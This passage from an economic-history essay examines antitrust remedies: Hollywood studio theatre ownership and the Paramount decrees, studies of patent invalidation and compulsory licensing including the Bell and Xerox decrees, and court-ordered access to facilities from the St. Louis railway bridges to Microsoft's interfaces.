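Five studios eventually owned large theatre chains: Paramount, Fox, Warner Brothers, RKO and MGM, whose parent was the theatre company Loew's. By the 1940s these "Big Five" owned only about 15 per cent of American theatres, but *Vertical Integration during the Hollywood Studio Era* (Hanssen, 2010) reports that they owned about 70 per cent of first-run theatres, which showed new films first. Big Five theatres produced nearly half of all film rentals.

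Hanssen doubts that the studios used their theatres to shut out rivals. He examined booking sheets from 23 ordinary Warner-owned cinemas in Wisconsin for the 1937–38 season and found that Warner's own films filled only 16 per cent of the showing days. Paramount and Fox films had the same share, and MGM's had 18 per cent. Warner did favour its own films in its grandest theatres, but such "movie palaces" made up only about 5 per cent of the Big Five's cinemas.

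These figures are good evidence that Warner did not discriminate against the other major studios, but much weaker evidence about how it treated outsiders. All the films in Hanssen's table came from the eight large companies, although one of them, United Artists, with 5 per cent, distributed the work of a few affiliated producers. The figures would also fit an arrangement in which the big studios opened their theatres to one another and to hardly anyone else. Silver describes a similar system, in which each major gave the others priority in its first-run theatres.

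Theatre ownership may also have had an ordinary business purpose. Nobody knew how popular a film would be until it opened, and a studio lost money whenever an unpopular film occupied a screen for its full booking. A studio that owned theatres could change the schedule without an argument over the contract. Hanssen finds that theatres were nearly three times as likely to cut a run short if the film came from a studio that owned theatres. This is a plausible reason for a studio to own theatres, but the studio could also have used them to exclude competitors.

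The order of events suggests that rising costs came first. Spending rose most sharply between about 1913 and 1918, and Zukor did not start buying theatres until 1919. High sunk costs gave the studios a stronger reason to secure screens, because a company that has spent $4 million on films needs somewhere to show them. Bakker includes this step in his account and counts block booking among the advantages of the companies that moved first.

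Cost alone probably cannot explain how concentrated the business became. Sutton's theory predicts only a minimum level of concentration, which Bakker puts at about 20 per cent of the market for the four largest producers. By Hanssen's figures, the eight large companies released 71 per cent of all features between 1937 and 1946, and nearly all the expensive ones, so the four largest must have released at least 35 per cent of all features. Bakker acknowledges that collusion and other circumstances can push concentration above the minimum, and control of first-run theatres is an obvious candidate.

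### Kodak's monopoly of raw film

Kodak still dominated raw film throughout this period, but the companies it harmed were now rival makers of film stock, not producers.

In June 1913, the government brought a monopoly suit against Kodak over its acquisitions, which ended with an order to sell some of its holdings (Crandall, 2001, *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*). Yet in the 1920s, the Federal Trade Commission found that Kodak had the near-complete monopoly of motion-picture film described earlier.

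The Commission's case concerned laboratories, which bought raw film in bulk to make prints for theatres. When imported film began to take business from Kodak, the company bought three laboratories large enough to threaten the others. It then agreed to keep its own laboratories idle as long as the others used only American-made film, most of which was Kodak's. The Commission ordered Kodak to end this arrangement and sell the laboratories.

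In *Federal Trade Commission v. Eastman Kodak* (1927), the Supreme Court ruled that the Commission had no power to order Kodak to sell its laboratories. The ban on the deal stood, but Kodak kept its dominant position in film and the laboratories that had given it the leverage to make the deal.

### The Paramount case

On 20 July 1938, the government sued the Big Five and the three other large film companies, Universal, Columbia and United Artists, which had no theatre chains. The war delayed the case, and the Supreme Court ruled against the companies in May 1948. It returned the question of theatre sales to the trial court, which required the sales in 1949.

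The resulting orders, known as the Paramount decrees, made three main changes:

- **Theatres.** The Big Five had to separate their cinemas from production and distribution.
- **Block booking.** None of the eight companies could rent films on condition that a theatre take others.
- **Runs and clearances.** The decrees outlawed the system that fixed the order in which theatres received a film and how long each had to wait.

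The 1916 decree against the Trust had lacked this kind of structural remedy. Paramount split into a film company and a theatre company on 31 December 1949. The other studios followed, but falling demand made theatres hard to sell at a reasonable price, and the process took until 1957.

### What changed after the theatre sales

Independent producers gained the most. Before the ruling they had made about 5 per cent of the top class of films, and by 1957 they were making more than half of all features, according to figures Silver takes from the economist Michael Conant. The two percentages measure different things, but the independents' share clearly rose. Independents could now get their films into first-run theatres and rent studio space the majors no longer needed, at around $100,000 for a major picture. Banks also became more willing to lend to them.

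Many independent producers still relied on a major studio for money and distribution. Warner Brothers advanced $1.6 million to independent producers in 1946 and $25.1 million in 1956. Of the 119 top-grossing films of 1952, only one came from outside the major companies, and it ranked last. Bakker concludes that the forced sale of the theatres did not reduce the studios' dominance of production and distribution. The decrees made it easier to produce a film, but a producer still needed a national distributor to sell it.

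Independent theatre owners, whose complaints had helped start the case, did much worse. One of their representatives testified that the studios had made 387 features a year before the separation and 240 after it. A studio without theatres had less reason to keep screens full, and it could charge more when fewer films were available. Silver estimates that film rentals rose from 27 per cent of the ticket price in 1948 to 34 per cent in 1954. Over the same period, the average exhibitor went from a net profit of 5.6 per cent to a loss of 1.7 per cent.

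Silver calculates that exhibitors would have made a 4 per cent profit in 1954 if the studios had kept their theatres. His work is a student dissertation, and its estimate of how theatres responded to rental prices uses only eleven annual observations, so the exact figure is not very reliable. Crandall, who consulted for Microsoft while it was fighting its own break-up, found that the decrees had no discernible effect on output and may have raised prices.

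The evidence on prices is better. *Does Vertical Integration Decrease Prices?* (Gil, 2015) uses data on 393 theatres in 26 cities from 1945 to 1955. Studio-owned theatres charged less and sold more tickets than others, and their prices rose faster after the studios sold them. Gil attributes this to double marginalisation, in which a distributor and a theatre each add a profit margin, raising the ticket price above what a single owner would charge.

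But a studio could avoid the second margin only on its own films, and Hanssen shows that most studio-owned cinemas mainly showed other companies' films. Gil's finding about prices may be right even if his explanation is incomplete. Either way, the decrees do not seem to have made tickets cheaper.

If the studios' practices had been hurting competitors without theatres, those competitors' shares should have risen when the Supreme Court ruled. De Vany and McMillan tested this in *Was the Antitrust Action that Broke Up the Movie Studios Good for the Movies?* (2004) and found that shares of producers with and without theatres fell by 4 to 12 per cent. According to Hanssen, the two took this as evidence that the practices had not harmed independents.

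The test is less decisive than it looks. Universal, Columbia and United Artists owned no theatre chains, but they were also defendants. Gil (2010) notes in *An empirical investigation of the Paramount antitrust case* that the ruling also barred them from block booking. Investors could have marked down companies in their position for that reason alone. The producers with the most to gain were often small firms or individuals with no publicly traded shares.

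### Television, streaming and the end of the decrees

Some economists think the decrees mattered less than television. An article from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes Crandall's later observation that the government made the studios sell their theatres just as television was about to reduce the theatres' value. Silver considers television, a free substitute for cheap second features, a likelier reason for their disappearance than the ban on block booking.

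The decline began too early for television or the decrees to explain its start. By Silver's figures, inflation-adjusted box-office receipts fell by 28 per cent between 1946 and 1948, before the studios began selling theatres and before most households had a television. That was almost two-thirds of the total fall between 1946 and 1955.

The Cato article argues that television cannot explain why ticket prices "soared" after the ruling. The average ticket price rose 23 per cent, from 43.3 cents in 1948 to 53.1 cents in 1955, while the producer price index that Silver uses rose 6 per cent. Prices therefore increased in real terms, though "soared" is a strong word. The article also says that independents' share of theatres fell from nearly two-thirds in 1947 to one-third in 1962. However, its figures conflict, because they show the large chains gaining nearly twice as many theatres as the independents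 lost while the total number fell.

Market power in film outlasted the litigation. Orbach (2004), in *Antitrust and Pricing in the Motion Picture Industry*, finds that companies with considerable market power almost always shaped how the industry set prices, despite decades of antitrust scrutiny.

The business news site PYMNTS reports that a federal court ended the decrees in August 2020, with a two-year transition period. Judge Analisa Torres pointed out that distributors relied less on theatres as streaming grew. Disney, by then the largest studio, owned no theatres, while RKO had nearly disappeared and MGM had released only three features in 2018. Netflix, Amazon and Apple were making films and showing them to their own subscribers, and the decrees had never applied to them.

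## Does cancelling or freely licensing patents bring rivals in?

The film cases don't isolate the effect of a court taking away a patent, because most of the Trust's patents were near expiry when judges ruled on them and the independents were already in business. Economists have found cleaner tests in later disputes by comparing patents that a court or government opened up with similar patents that stayed closed.

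In some of these disputes, a court declared the patent invalid. In others, the patent stayed in force under a compulsory licence, which required its owner to let others use it, free or at a set price. Other firms usually invented more afterwards in both cases. The evidence for this is much weaker where the patent's owner also controlled the market in which rivals would have had to sell.

### When a court cancels a patent

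Comparing invalidated patents with ones that survived a challenge can mislead, because owners spend more on defending patents in promising fields, which other inventors might have entered anyway. Galasso and Schankerman (2015) avoided this problem in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* by using the random assignment of judges at the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals. A computer picks three judges for each case, and the majority decides. One judge voted to invalidate in 24 per cent of cases and another in 76 per cent, so a patent's survival depends partly on chance.

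For each case, Galasso and Schankerman calculated the chance that its panel would invalidate the patent, using the judges' votes in all their other cases:

P = f₁f₂f₃ + f₁f₂(1 − f₃) + f₁(1 − f₂)f₃ + (1 − f₁)f₂f₃

Here f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the rates at which the three judges vote for invalidity. A panel of three judges who each vote for invalidity 30 per cent of the time would invalidate about 22 per cent of patents. If each did so 60 per cent of the time, the panel would invalidate about 65 per cent. Because judges are assigned to panels at random, this difference is unrelated to how promising the technology is.

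The sample covered 1,357 rulings between 1983 and 2008. The court invalidated at least part of the patent in 39 per cent of them. The study measured later invention by counting how often other owners' new patents cited the disputed one in the five years after the ruling. Applicants must cite relevant earlier patents even after a court has voided them, so citations remain a usable measure for invalidated patents.

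Invalidating a patent raised citations to it by about 50 per cent on average. The rise began only after two years, which is more consistent with new research than with publicity from the court case. The effect varied widely, and for most patents the study found no detectable effect. Citations rose by an estimated 178 per cent in computers and communications, 203 per cent in electronics, and 320 per cent in medical instruments and biotechnology. They did not rise significantly in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technologies. The electronics result is less reliable than the other two because it disappears when the field is analysed separately.

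Company size mattered even more, because the whole effect came from small firms building on the patents of large ones. The number of small firms citing a patent rose by 285 per cent when a large company lost it, but there was no significant effect when the owner was small or medium-sized.

Galasso and Schankerman think the reason is that licence negotiations break down. In an invented example of their model, an improvement would cost $10 million to develop and is equally likely to be worth $12 million or $18 million. The small firm that wants to develop it knows its value, but the patent owner does not. The firm would accept a licence fee of $2 million in either case. It would accept $8 million only if the improvement is worth $18 million, but that fee earns the owner $4 million on average, so the owner asks for the higher fee. Half of such improvements are then never made, though all were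 worth more than they would cost to develop.

Without the patent, nobody needs a licence, but two firms may each hold back for fear that the other will finish first. With these numbers, at least one firm in the model goes ahead 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent under the patent. If the higher value were only 20 per cent likely, the owner would earn more by asking for $2 million. Every project would then go ahead under the patent, and cancelling it would reduce the figure to 64 per cent. Cancellation can therefore help or hurt later invention, depending on how well the patent owner and later inventors can bargain.

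The patents in the study were also unusual. Only about one in 2,000 patents granted between 1980 and 1999 reached a Federal Circuit ruling on validity, and those tended to be valuable and to leave plenty of room for further work. The effect is probably smaller for ordinary patents. The Trust was a large owner facing many small firms, the situation in which the study found its effect. But cameras and projectors were largely mechanical inventions, and the study found no effect in that field.

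### The seized German patents

A firm with the legal right to use an invention may still not know how to make it work. The American chemical industry had this problem after the First World War. German firms had received 70 per cent of the American patents on synthetic organic compounds granted between 1900 and 1910. In 1917 Congress let American firms use enemy-owned patents for the war effort, and it confiscated those patents a week before the armistice in November 1918. The Chemical Foundation then licensed 727 of the chemical patents to 326 American firms, mostly between 1919 and 1922.

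In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) asked whether this made American chemists more or less inventive. Cheap access to German technology might have discouraged them from developing their own. They used nearly 129,000 patents from 1875 to 1939, divided into 7,248 narrow fields of chemistry. American firms had licensed at least one German patent in 336 of those fields. The study compared the change in domestic patenting in these 336 fields with the change in the others.

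American inventors obtained about 0.15 more patents a year in each licensed field, an increase of 20 to 25 per cent. The increase did not become statistically significant until 1927 and was largest for patents granted after 1931. Since the Patent Office took two or three years to grant a patent, the strongest response in applications began around 1928, six to nine years after most of the licences. It lasted through the 1930s, when inventors obtained nearly 60 per cent more patents a year.

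The delay probably occurred because the patents left out so much. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from the confiscated German patents and failed. The German company BASF had withheld critical details from its patent on the Haber-Bosch process, and American firms took nearly ten years to replicate it. Firms seem to have learned mainly by making the products themselves. Du Pont's own licences had about four times as much effect on its inventions as licences held by other firms.

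The American firms chose which patents to license, which could bias the estimate. They may have picked fields where demand was about to grow, which would exaggerate the effect, or fields where Americans were far behind, which would hide some of it. Moser and Voena therefore repeated the analysis using all the patents that firms could have licensed and got similar results. They also looked at French inventors, who could not get these licences, and found no increase.

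Baten, Bianchi and Moser found in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention* that German invention rose by 28 per cent in the fields where the United States had licensed German patents. This eases the concern that compulsory licensing discourages the inventors who lose control of their patents. But inventors could regard a wartime seizure as a one-off, and might react differently to a government that seized patents regularly.

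A delay of six to nine years would have used up much of a patent's seventeen-year term. Film producers had an easier time than chemists because they could hire experienced camera operators and directors from the Trust's members.

### The 1956 Bell decree

The American telephone system is the most relevant test, because the company that owned the patents also controlled most of the customers. The American Telephone & Telegraph Company (AT&T) headed a group of businesses called the Bell System. Its operating companies controlled 98 per cent of long-distance facilities and 85 per cent of local ones. They bought all their equipment from AT&T's manufacturer, Western Electric, so it had more than 90 per cent of the equipment market. Bell Laboratories, the group's research arm, invented the transistor and held patents in dozens of fields.

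In January 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies. It also wanted AT&T to buy equipment through competitive bidding and license its patents at reasonable royalties. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Laboratories for military research, lobbied to keep the group together. The Attorney General eventually asked Bell to propose concessions that would do it "no real injury", and Bell offered to license its patents.

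The two sides settled on 24 January 1956, forty years to the day after the decree against the Trust. Bell had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and its future ones at reasonable royalties. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. But Bell kept Western Electric, and its operating companies could still buy exclusively from it.

The result disappointed the government, but it helped economists study the effect of licensing alone. Antitrust settlements often combine licensing with a forced sale, which makes their effects hard to separate, but here the licences came without a break-up. Also, 58 per cent of the patents mainly concerned industries in which Bell did not compete. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) could therefore compare the effect of the same licences in a market that Bell controlled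 and in markets that it did not. They found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

The study's 2017 working paper matched 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same year and area of technology that other inventors had cited equally often before the lawsuit. Companies cited the two groups at the same rate until 1954. They began citing the Bell patents more often in 1955, when news of the likely settlement was getting out. The gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

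The table shows citations per 100 Bell patents per year. The first two percentages are the study's own, and the last two come from applying its method to its rounded figures.

| Who cited the Bell patents | Expected without the decree | Extra after the decree | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other companies and inventors | 11.5 | 2.0 | 17% |
| Young, small firms and individual inventors | 4.4 | 1.4 | 32% |
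| Same group, outside telecommunications | 3.5 | 1.1 | 31% |
| Same group, inside telecommunications | 0.9 | 0.3 (not statistically significant) | 33% |

Older and larger companies increased their citations by only about 6 per cent. Small firms probably gained more because Bell had preferred to swap patents, and small firms had few to offer. Their larger gain agrees with the Federal Circuit study, which used quite different data.

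Watzinger and colleagues also checked whether citations rose because Bell's technology had become more popular. General Electric, Westinghouse, RCA and ITT already had the right to use Bell's patents, so the decree gave them nothing new, and their citations of those patents did not increase. The increase among other companies did not come from scientists who had left Bell and taken their knowledge with them.

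The finding for telecommunications is less certain than the headline claim. The authors sorted the citing patents by how likely manufacturers were to use them in telephone equipment, and nearly all the extra citations came from patents unlikely to be used there. But small firms already made few citations in telecommunications, so even an increase of a third would add very few. The estimate of 0.3 is too imprecise to distinguish such an increase from none. In a broader count, patent applications in communications rose by 1.4 a year per narrow technology class, compared with 2.7 elsewhere. Invention in telecommunications may therefore have risen a little.

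The evidence that the equipment market stayed closed is stronger and does not depend on citations. VoxEU's *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation* explains that Bell's operating companies refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric had not made. One witness told Congress that a licence to make patented equipment was of little use to a company with nobody to sell it to. A House subcommittee concluded in 1959 that the decree had let Bell's equipment monopoly continue. New firms that tried to enter in the 1960s and 1970s met further obstruction. In 1974 the government brought a second, very similar lawsuit, which ended with the break-up of the Bell System.

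The decree reduced L, the cost of legal exclusion in the entry condition, in every industry. A maker of measuring instruments or car parts could then use Bell's inventions and sell to anyone. A telephone maker could use them too, but its expected revenue was still tiny because Bell owned most of the potential buyers.

The Trust's hold on theatres, by contrast, depended on its projector patents and licences, so a ruling against those could also weaken its control over its rivals' customers. The studios that replaced it owned many of the best theatres outright, much as Bell owned the telephone companies, and no patent ruling could have changed that.

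Outside telecommunications, the decree seems to have helped new companies form. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said the antitrust suit had allowed the independent semiconductor industry "to really get started". He linked Bell's liberal licensing to the founding of Shockley Semiconductor and to Texas Instruments' move into the field. The licences may not fully explain this. The decree also barred Bell from these industries, so newcomers knew that Bell, which had invented the technology, would never compete with them.

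The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) values the additional patents at up to $5.8 billion. This is an upper limit because the working paper's version of the calculation assumes that none of the later inventions would have existed without the free licences.

### The 1975 Xerox decree

Xerox also dominated the market its patents covered, but rivals did enter that market. In 1972 it had close to 95 per cent of the American market for plain-paper copiers, which print on ordinary paper instead of specially coated sheets. It held more than 2,000 patents and refused to license them to any other maker of these copiers. When IBM launched a plain-paper copier in 1970 and Litton followed in 1972, Xerox sued both. In late 1972 the Federal Trade Commission accused Xerox of monopolising the market, and Xerox settled in 1975.

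The settlement required Xerox to license its copier patents to anyone, in the United States and abroad. Each firm got its first three licences free, and Xerox could charge at most 1.5 per cent of the firm's revenues for more. The settlement also covered new patents until 1981 and required Xerox to drop its infringement suits. *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation* (Mamrak, 2023) reports that more than a dozen firms entered the American market during the 1970s, including Kodak, Canon and Ricoh. Between 1972 and 1977, copier prices fell by more than 30 per cent. Xerox's share of net new placements, a measure of newly installed machines, fell from nearly 100 per cent to below 20 per cent.

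These figures show that rivals entered the market, but the decree cannot account for all of that entry. The figures start three years before the settlement, and IBM and Litton were already selling copiers by then. Xerox also had to end a discount for its largest customers. IBM and Kodak competed with Xerox in large, fast machines, while Japanese entrants such as Canon and Ricoh built small, cheap desktop copiers for customers Xerox had largely ignored.

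To isolate the effect of the licences, Mamrak compared 2,210 narrow areas of technology between 1970 and 1985 by the share of each area's patents that Xerox had to license. Licensing led other firms to file about 160 more patent applications a year, an increase of only 1.4 per cent, but these areas also included many inventions unrelated to copiers.

Almost all of the increase came from established Japanese companies that already had patents in related technology. Start-ups did not benefit, and the effect on American firms was close to zero. This is nearly the reverse of the Bell result, where small newcomers gained most. The reason may be that building a copier took more manufacturing experience than a start-up was likely to have.

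Some entrants said patents were not their only problem. Van Dyk, which entered the copier market in 1973, complained in *Van Dyk Research Corp. v. Xerox Corp.* (1979) that Xerox had accustomed customers to renting copiers. A newcomer that rents out its machines has to pay for building them long before the rent covers the cost, and Van Dyk said it could not raise enough capital. It was suing Xerox, so it had a reason to exaggerate, but a patent licence would not have solved this problem.

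*US Antitrust as an Anti-Competitiveness Weapon* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, calls the settlement a "shakedown" and argues that Xerox's profits were modest. In 1968 its profit margin was 11.1 per cent, slightly below the American average. But a margin on sales is a poor test of monopoly, and by return on shareholders' equity Xerox was the seventeenth most profitable company in the country, according to the Commission. Critics have a stronger case when they say that the decree helped foreign competitors. That matters for industrial policy, but Japanese companies still gave Xerox competition, and American customers paid less for their copiers.

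Mamrak has since published the study in a journal as *Patents, Antitrust, and Innovation*, with the same main conclusions.

### What patents and citations leave out

All five statistical studies measure invention rather than entry. A company may use a newly available patent to copy an existing product, sell it cheaply and never patent anything itself. An independent producer filming with an Edison-type camera in 1910 would not have appeared in this kind of data, though it was the kind of competitor the Trust wanted to stop. An inventor can also cite a patent, obtain a new one and never sell a product. Patent examiners add citations too, sometimes to work the inventor may not have known about.

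Galasso and Schankerman could check their results against actual products in two fields, because companies must register new drugs and medical devices with the government. Invalidating a patent led to more new medical devices but had no effect on the number of new drugs, which matches the citation results.

The percentages are also hard to compare, so a larger one does not mean that more rivals entered. The 50 per cent rise after invalidation concerns a small group of valuable patents. The 17 per cent rise after the Bell decree amounts to two extra citations a year for every 100 patents, and the 1.4 per cent for Xerox is a share of all patenting in broad areas of technology.

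None of the studies estimates the effect on prices or market shares. The figures for Xerox are simple before-and-after comparisons, and the Bell study relies on historical accounts to describe the equipment market. A court that wants to know whether cancelling a patent will bring in competitors has to infer the answer from what happened to invention.

### When removing the patent was enough

Removing patents brings rivals in only if patents were the main obstacle. The Commission seems to have judged this correctly with Xerox. It dropped nearly all of its original demands to ban a long list of pricing practices, but insisted on the licences. Charles River Associates, the consultancy where Mamrak works, adds in *How compulsory licensing shaped innovation in the Xerox case* (2026) that entrants must also be well placed to use the technology. The Japanese copier makers were, while American chemical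 firms in 1919 needed years to catch up.

Entrants also need customers the patent owner does not control. Xerox leased its machines to thousands of separate offices, and each could rent its next copier from someone else. But a telephone manufacturer in 1956 had hardly anyone to sell to except Bell.

Finally, the patent must have been keeping out firms that could not buy a licence. Xerox refused to license its rivals at any price, as the Trust refused Thanhouser. If owners and users can agree on a fee, cancelling the patent may save the users money without bringing in anyone new.

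The film independents met most of these conditions in 1910. They had skilled staff, French film stock and about 3,000 theatres willing to show their pictures, and a one-reel film was cheap to make. The camera patent was one of the few serious obstacles left, so a ruling against it would have helped them. By 1918 a new producer needed expensive stars and a national distributor, and the end of the Latham patent that year did not help it get either.

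## What happens when courts order access to plants, networks and platforms?

When a court voids a patent claim, anyone may use the invention without asking its former owner. But a bridge or a telephone network still has an owner after the judgment, and rivals can use it only if the owner shares or sells it. Otherwise, they have to build their own.

A court that orders sharing has to decide who qualifies, what they pay and what quality of service they get, and someone has to check that the owner complies. The price alone can defeat the order. In the entry condition R > K + L, an access fee is part of K. If an outsider's other costs are C, and it needs q units of access at a fee of a each, it enters only when

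R > C + aq

Any fee above (R − C) / q therefore keeps a company out as surely as a refusal would. Suppose a chatbot company earns $2 a month from each user (R), spends $1 of that on everything except the platform fee (C), and sends 100 messages per user through another company's platform (q). A fee of more than one cent a message would make it unprofitable.

Digital facilities are easier to share in some ways. A software interface, the set of commands one program uses to work with another, doesn't get congested as quickly as a bridge. But rivals need accurate documentation, and the owner can break their products by changing the interface. Data is more like a patent because many companies can use it at once, but search data soon goes out of date, so the owner has to keep supplying updates.

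### The American duty to deal

American companies can normally choose their customers. The main exception is the duty to deal, a legal obligation to supply a rival. Its best-known version is the essential facilities doctrine, under which a monopolist may have to share something it controls if its rivals need it and cannot reasonably duplicate it.

The doctrine's usual starting point is the Supreme Court's 1912 ruling in *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association*. Twenty-four railways met at St. Louis, and an association owned by fourteen of them had acquired both railway bridges over the Mississippi and the main ferry company. Justice Lurton wrote the opinion, six weeks after his opinion in *A.B. Dick* had strengthened the Edison Trust's position. He let the association keep the crossings because a unified terminal had advantages, but required it to offer every railway joint ownership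 on equal terms and to let railways that didn't join use the crossings for a reasonable charge. If the members failed to reorganise, the court would break up the association. The order was fairly practical because the members already shared the crossings, so the court could judge other railways' terms against theirs.

The court went further in *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), which concerned a single owner. Otter Tail sold electricity in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some towns wanted to run their own local systems, it refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power from other suppliers over its lines. The court ruled against it, four to three. The Federal Power Commission already had authority to order connections between electricity systems, which made the remedy easier to administer. The dissenters saw that authority as a reason to leave the matter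 to the commission.

A federal appeals court gave the doctrine its standard form in *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), a suit by a new long-distance telephone company. A plaintiff had to prove four things:

- A monopolist controls the essential facility.
- A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
- The monopolist has denied the competitor its use.
- The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

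In *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict for Highlands without deciding whether Aspen Skiing's mountains were an essential facility. Aspen Skiing owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and Highlands owned the fourth. The two companies had sold a joint lift ticket for years. Aspen Skiing ended the arrangement after Highlands rejected a much smaller fixed share of the revenue, and then refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets even at the full retail price. Highlands' share of the local market fell from about 20 per cent to 11 per cent in four years. The Court based its decision on evidence that Aspen Skiing had turned down sales it would ordinarily have wanted, without a good business reason.

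The court then narrowed the duty sharply in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A 1996 statute required local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors, and Verizon had filled its rivals' orders badly. A New York law firm that bought telephone service from one of those rivals sued under the Sherman Act. Justice Scalia rejected the claim and described *Aspen* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. He reasoned that Verizon had not given up a profitable, voluntary arrangement and that a regulator was already overseeing the leases. He also wrote that the Supreme Court had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine and did not need to accept or reject it now.

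Lower courts have since read *Aspen* narrowly. In *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, considered Microsoft's decision to withdraw some Windows 95 interfaces from outside software makers. Novell had to show that Microsoft had ended a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement, and that it had given up short-term profit in a way that made sense only as a means of harming competition. Novell failed to show the second.

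Under this test, a company that has never dealt with its rivals is legally safer than one that dealt with them for a while and then stopped. This gives the owner of a new platform a reason to keep it closed from the beginning.

### Would owners still build?

In *Trinko*, Scalia gave three reasons for caution about forced sharing. A company may not build a valuable facility if it expects to have to share it, and its rivals may not build alternatives if they can use the existing one. Judges are badly placed to set prices and terms. And forcing competitors to negotiate can help them collude.

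There is evidence that requiring companies to share access discourages investment. In *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, Michał Grajek and Lars-Hendrik Röller (2012) studied more than 70 fixed-line telephone operators in 20 European countries over ten years. They found that stricter access rules went with less investment, both by individual operators and across the industry. Regulators also tended to tighten the rules after the established companies had invested, as an investor would fear. But regulators set these rules in advance for a whole industry, so a court order against one company after a finding of illegal conduct might have a smaller effect.

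The usual reply is that rivals can pay for access. The economist William Baumol helped develop a formula under which the owner charges the cost of access plus the profit it loses when a rival takes the sale. Suppose the owner sells a complete service for $10. The network costs it $1 and selling the service costs it $4, so it earns $5. Under Baumol's rule, it charges rivals $6 for the network. A rival that also charges customers $10 has $4 left to cover its selling costs, so it makes money only if those costs are lower than the owner's.

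The owner then keeps both its incentive to build and its monopoly profit, and customers may still pay close to $10. A lower fee would help customers more but put more of the owner's return at risk, and no formula avoids this choice. The case for a low fee is stronger when the public paid for the facility or the law protected its owner from competition, because the owner took less of the risk.

### The European rule

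Article 102 of the European Union's main treaty forbids the abuse of a dominant position, and a rival does not have to show that the owner previously dealt with it. In *Bronner* (1998), a much larger competitor refused to let an Austrian newspaper publisher use its home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice said the publisher had to prove that the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from it in the newspaper market, that the refusal had no objective justification, and that the network was indispensable. The publisher lost. It could use the post, shops and kiosks, and being too small to afford its own network did not make the competitor's indispensable. It had to show that a second network would be uneconomic even for a newspaper as large as its competitor's.

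*Bronner* protects owners nearly as much as American law does, and the court's adviser in the case shared the worry about investment. But in February 2025 the Court of Justice made a large exception in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google had refused to make the system work with an app for finding charging points. The court held that access need not be indispensable if a dominant company developed its platform so that other companies could use it. Google could still refuse on grounds such as security. It could also refuse if it had no suitable template, but it might then have to develop one within a reasonable time and for an appropriate fee. *Trinko* would probably have made the same claim difficult to win in an American court.

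### The government's aluminium plants

The aluminium industry gained competitors mainly because a facility changed owners. Alcoa made about 90 per cent of the new aluminium ingot sold in the United States when the government sued it in April 1937. Alcoa won at trial, but in March 1945 a federal appeals court found that it had monopolised the ingot market. Learned Hand, who wrote the opinion, had ordered Biograph to supply William Fox 33 years earlier.

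Hand did not order a break-up, and left the remedy until officials had decided what to do with the aluminium plants that the government had paid for during the war. Alcoa had built and run most of these plants, and by 1945 the government owned about half of the country's smelting capacity. A 1944 law required officials to discourage monopoly when they sold war property, and in 1946 Reynolds and Kaiser bought or leased most of the plants for much less than they had cost to build. Alcoa also gave up royalties on a patented process that one of the plants needed. When another judge took up the remedy in 1950, Alcoa had about half of the country's capacity, Reynolds 31 per cent and Kaiser 18 per cent. He declined to split Alcoa but ordered its main shareholders to give up their holdings in either Alcoa or its Canadian sister company.

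The antitrust case deserves some of the credit, because a company that a court had just found to be a monopolist was in a poor position to ask for the rest of the industry's plants. But Reynolds had started smelting in 1941 with a federal loan, four years before the ruling, and Hand's opinion did not provide any company with a smelter. Government money reduced K directly, and a similar victory in peacetime would have come without spare plants.

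### Splitting the telephone network

The government sued AT&T a second time in November 1974, after the free patent licences of 1956 had left the Bell System's hold on telephone equipment intact. The parties agreed on a break-up in January 1982, and it took effect on 1 January 1984. Seven regional companies took over the local networks. AT&T kept the long-distance business, its equipment manufacturer and Bell Laboratories.

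AT&T's long-distance competitors depended on local lines to reach their customers. Before the break-up, someone using MCI typically had to dial a local number, an access code and then the number they wanted, more than twenty digits in all. The decree required the local companies to connect every long-distance carrier on the same terms as AT&T, and they phased this in between September 1984 and September 1986. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 per cent in 1984 to less than half in 1996.

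Some of this competition began before the decree. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the industry's regulator, had allowed MCI to offer private lines in 1969 and had also forced the Bell companies to accept other manufacturers' equipment on their networks. After the 1984 break-up, the local companies no longer belonged to a long-distance carrier, so they had much less reason to treat MCI badly. That made the equal-access rule easier to enforce than Verizon's later duty to lease its network to companies competing for its own customers. Even so, a federal judge spent twelve years supervising the decree, and local service remained largely a monopoly throughout.

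### Microsoft's interfaces

American and European authorities both tried to open up Microsoft's software without breaking up the company. The US government and a group of states sued in May 1998. A trial judge ordered a break-up in June 2000. A year later, an appeals court threw out that order but upheld much of the finding of illegal monopoly. A later settlement required Microsoft to license the protocols, or communication rules, that desktop Windows used to work with Microsoft's server software.

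Microsoft began offering licences in August 2002, but few companies signed up at first, and the documentation was poor. In January 2008 the judge extended parts of the decree because Microsoft had still not produced complete documentation, more than five years after it was due. The decree ended in May 2011.

The European case began in December 1998 with a complaint from the server maker Sun Microsystems. In March 2004 the European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and gave it 120 days to disclose the information that competing servers needed to work with Windows. Nine days later Sun settled with Microsoft for nearly $2 billion, so Sun was no longer pressing for access by the time the information became available.

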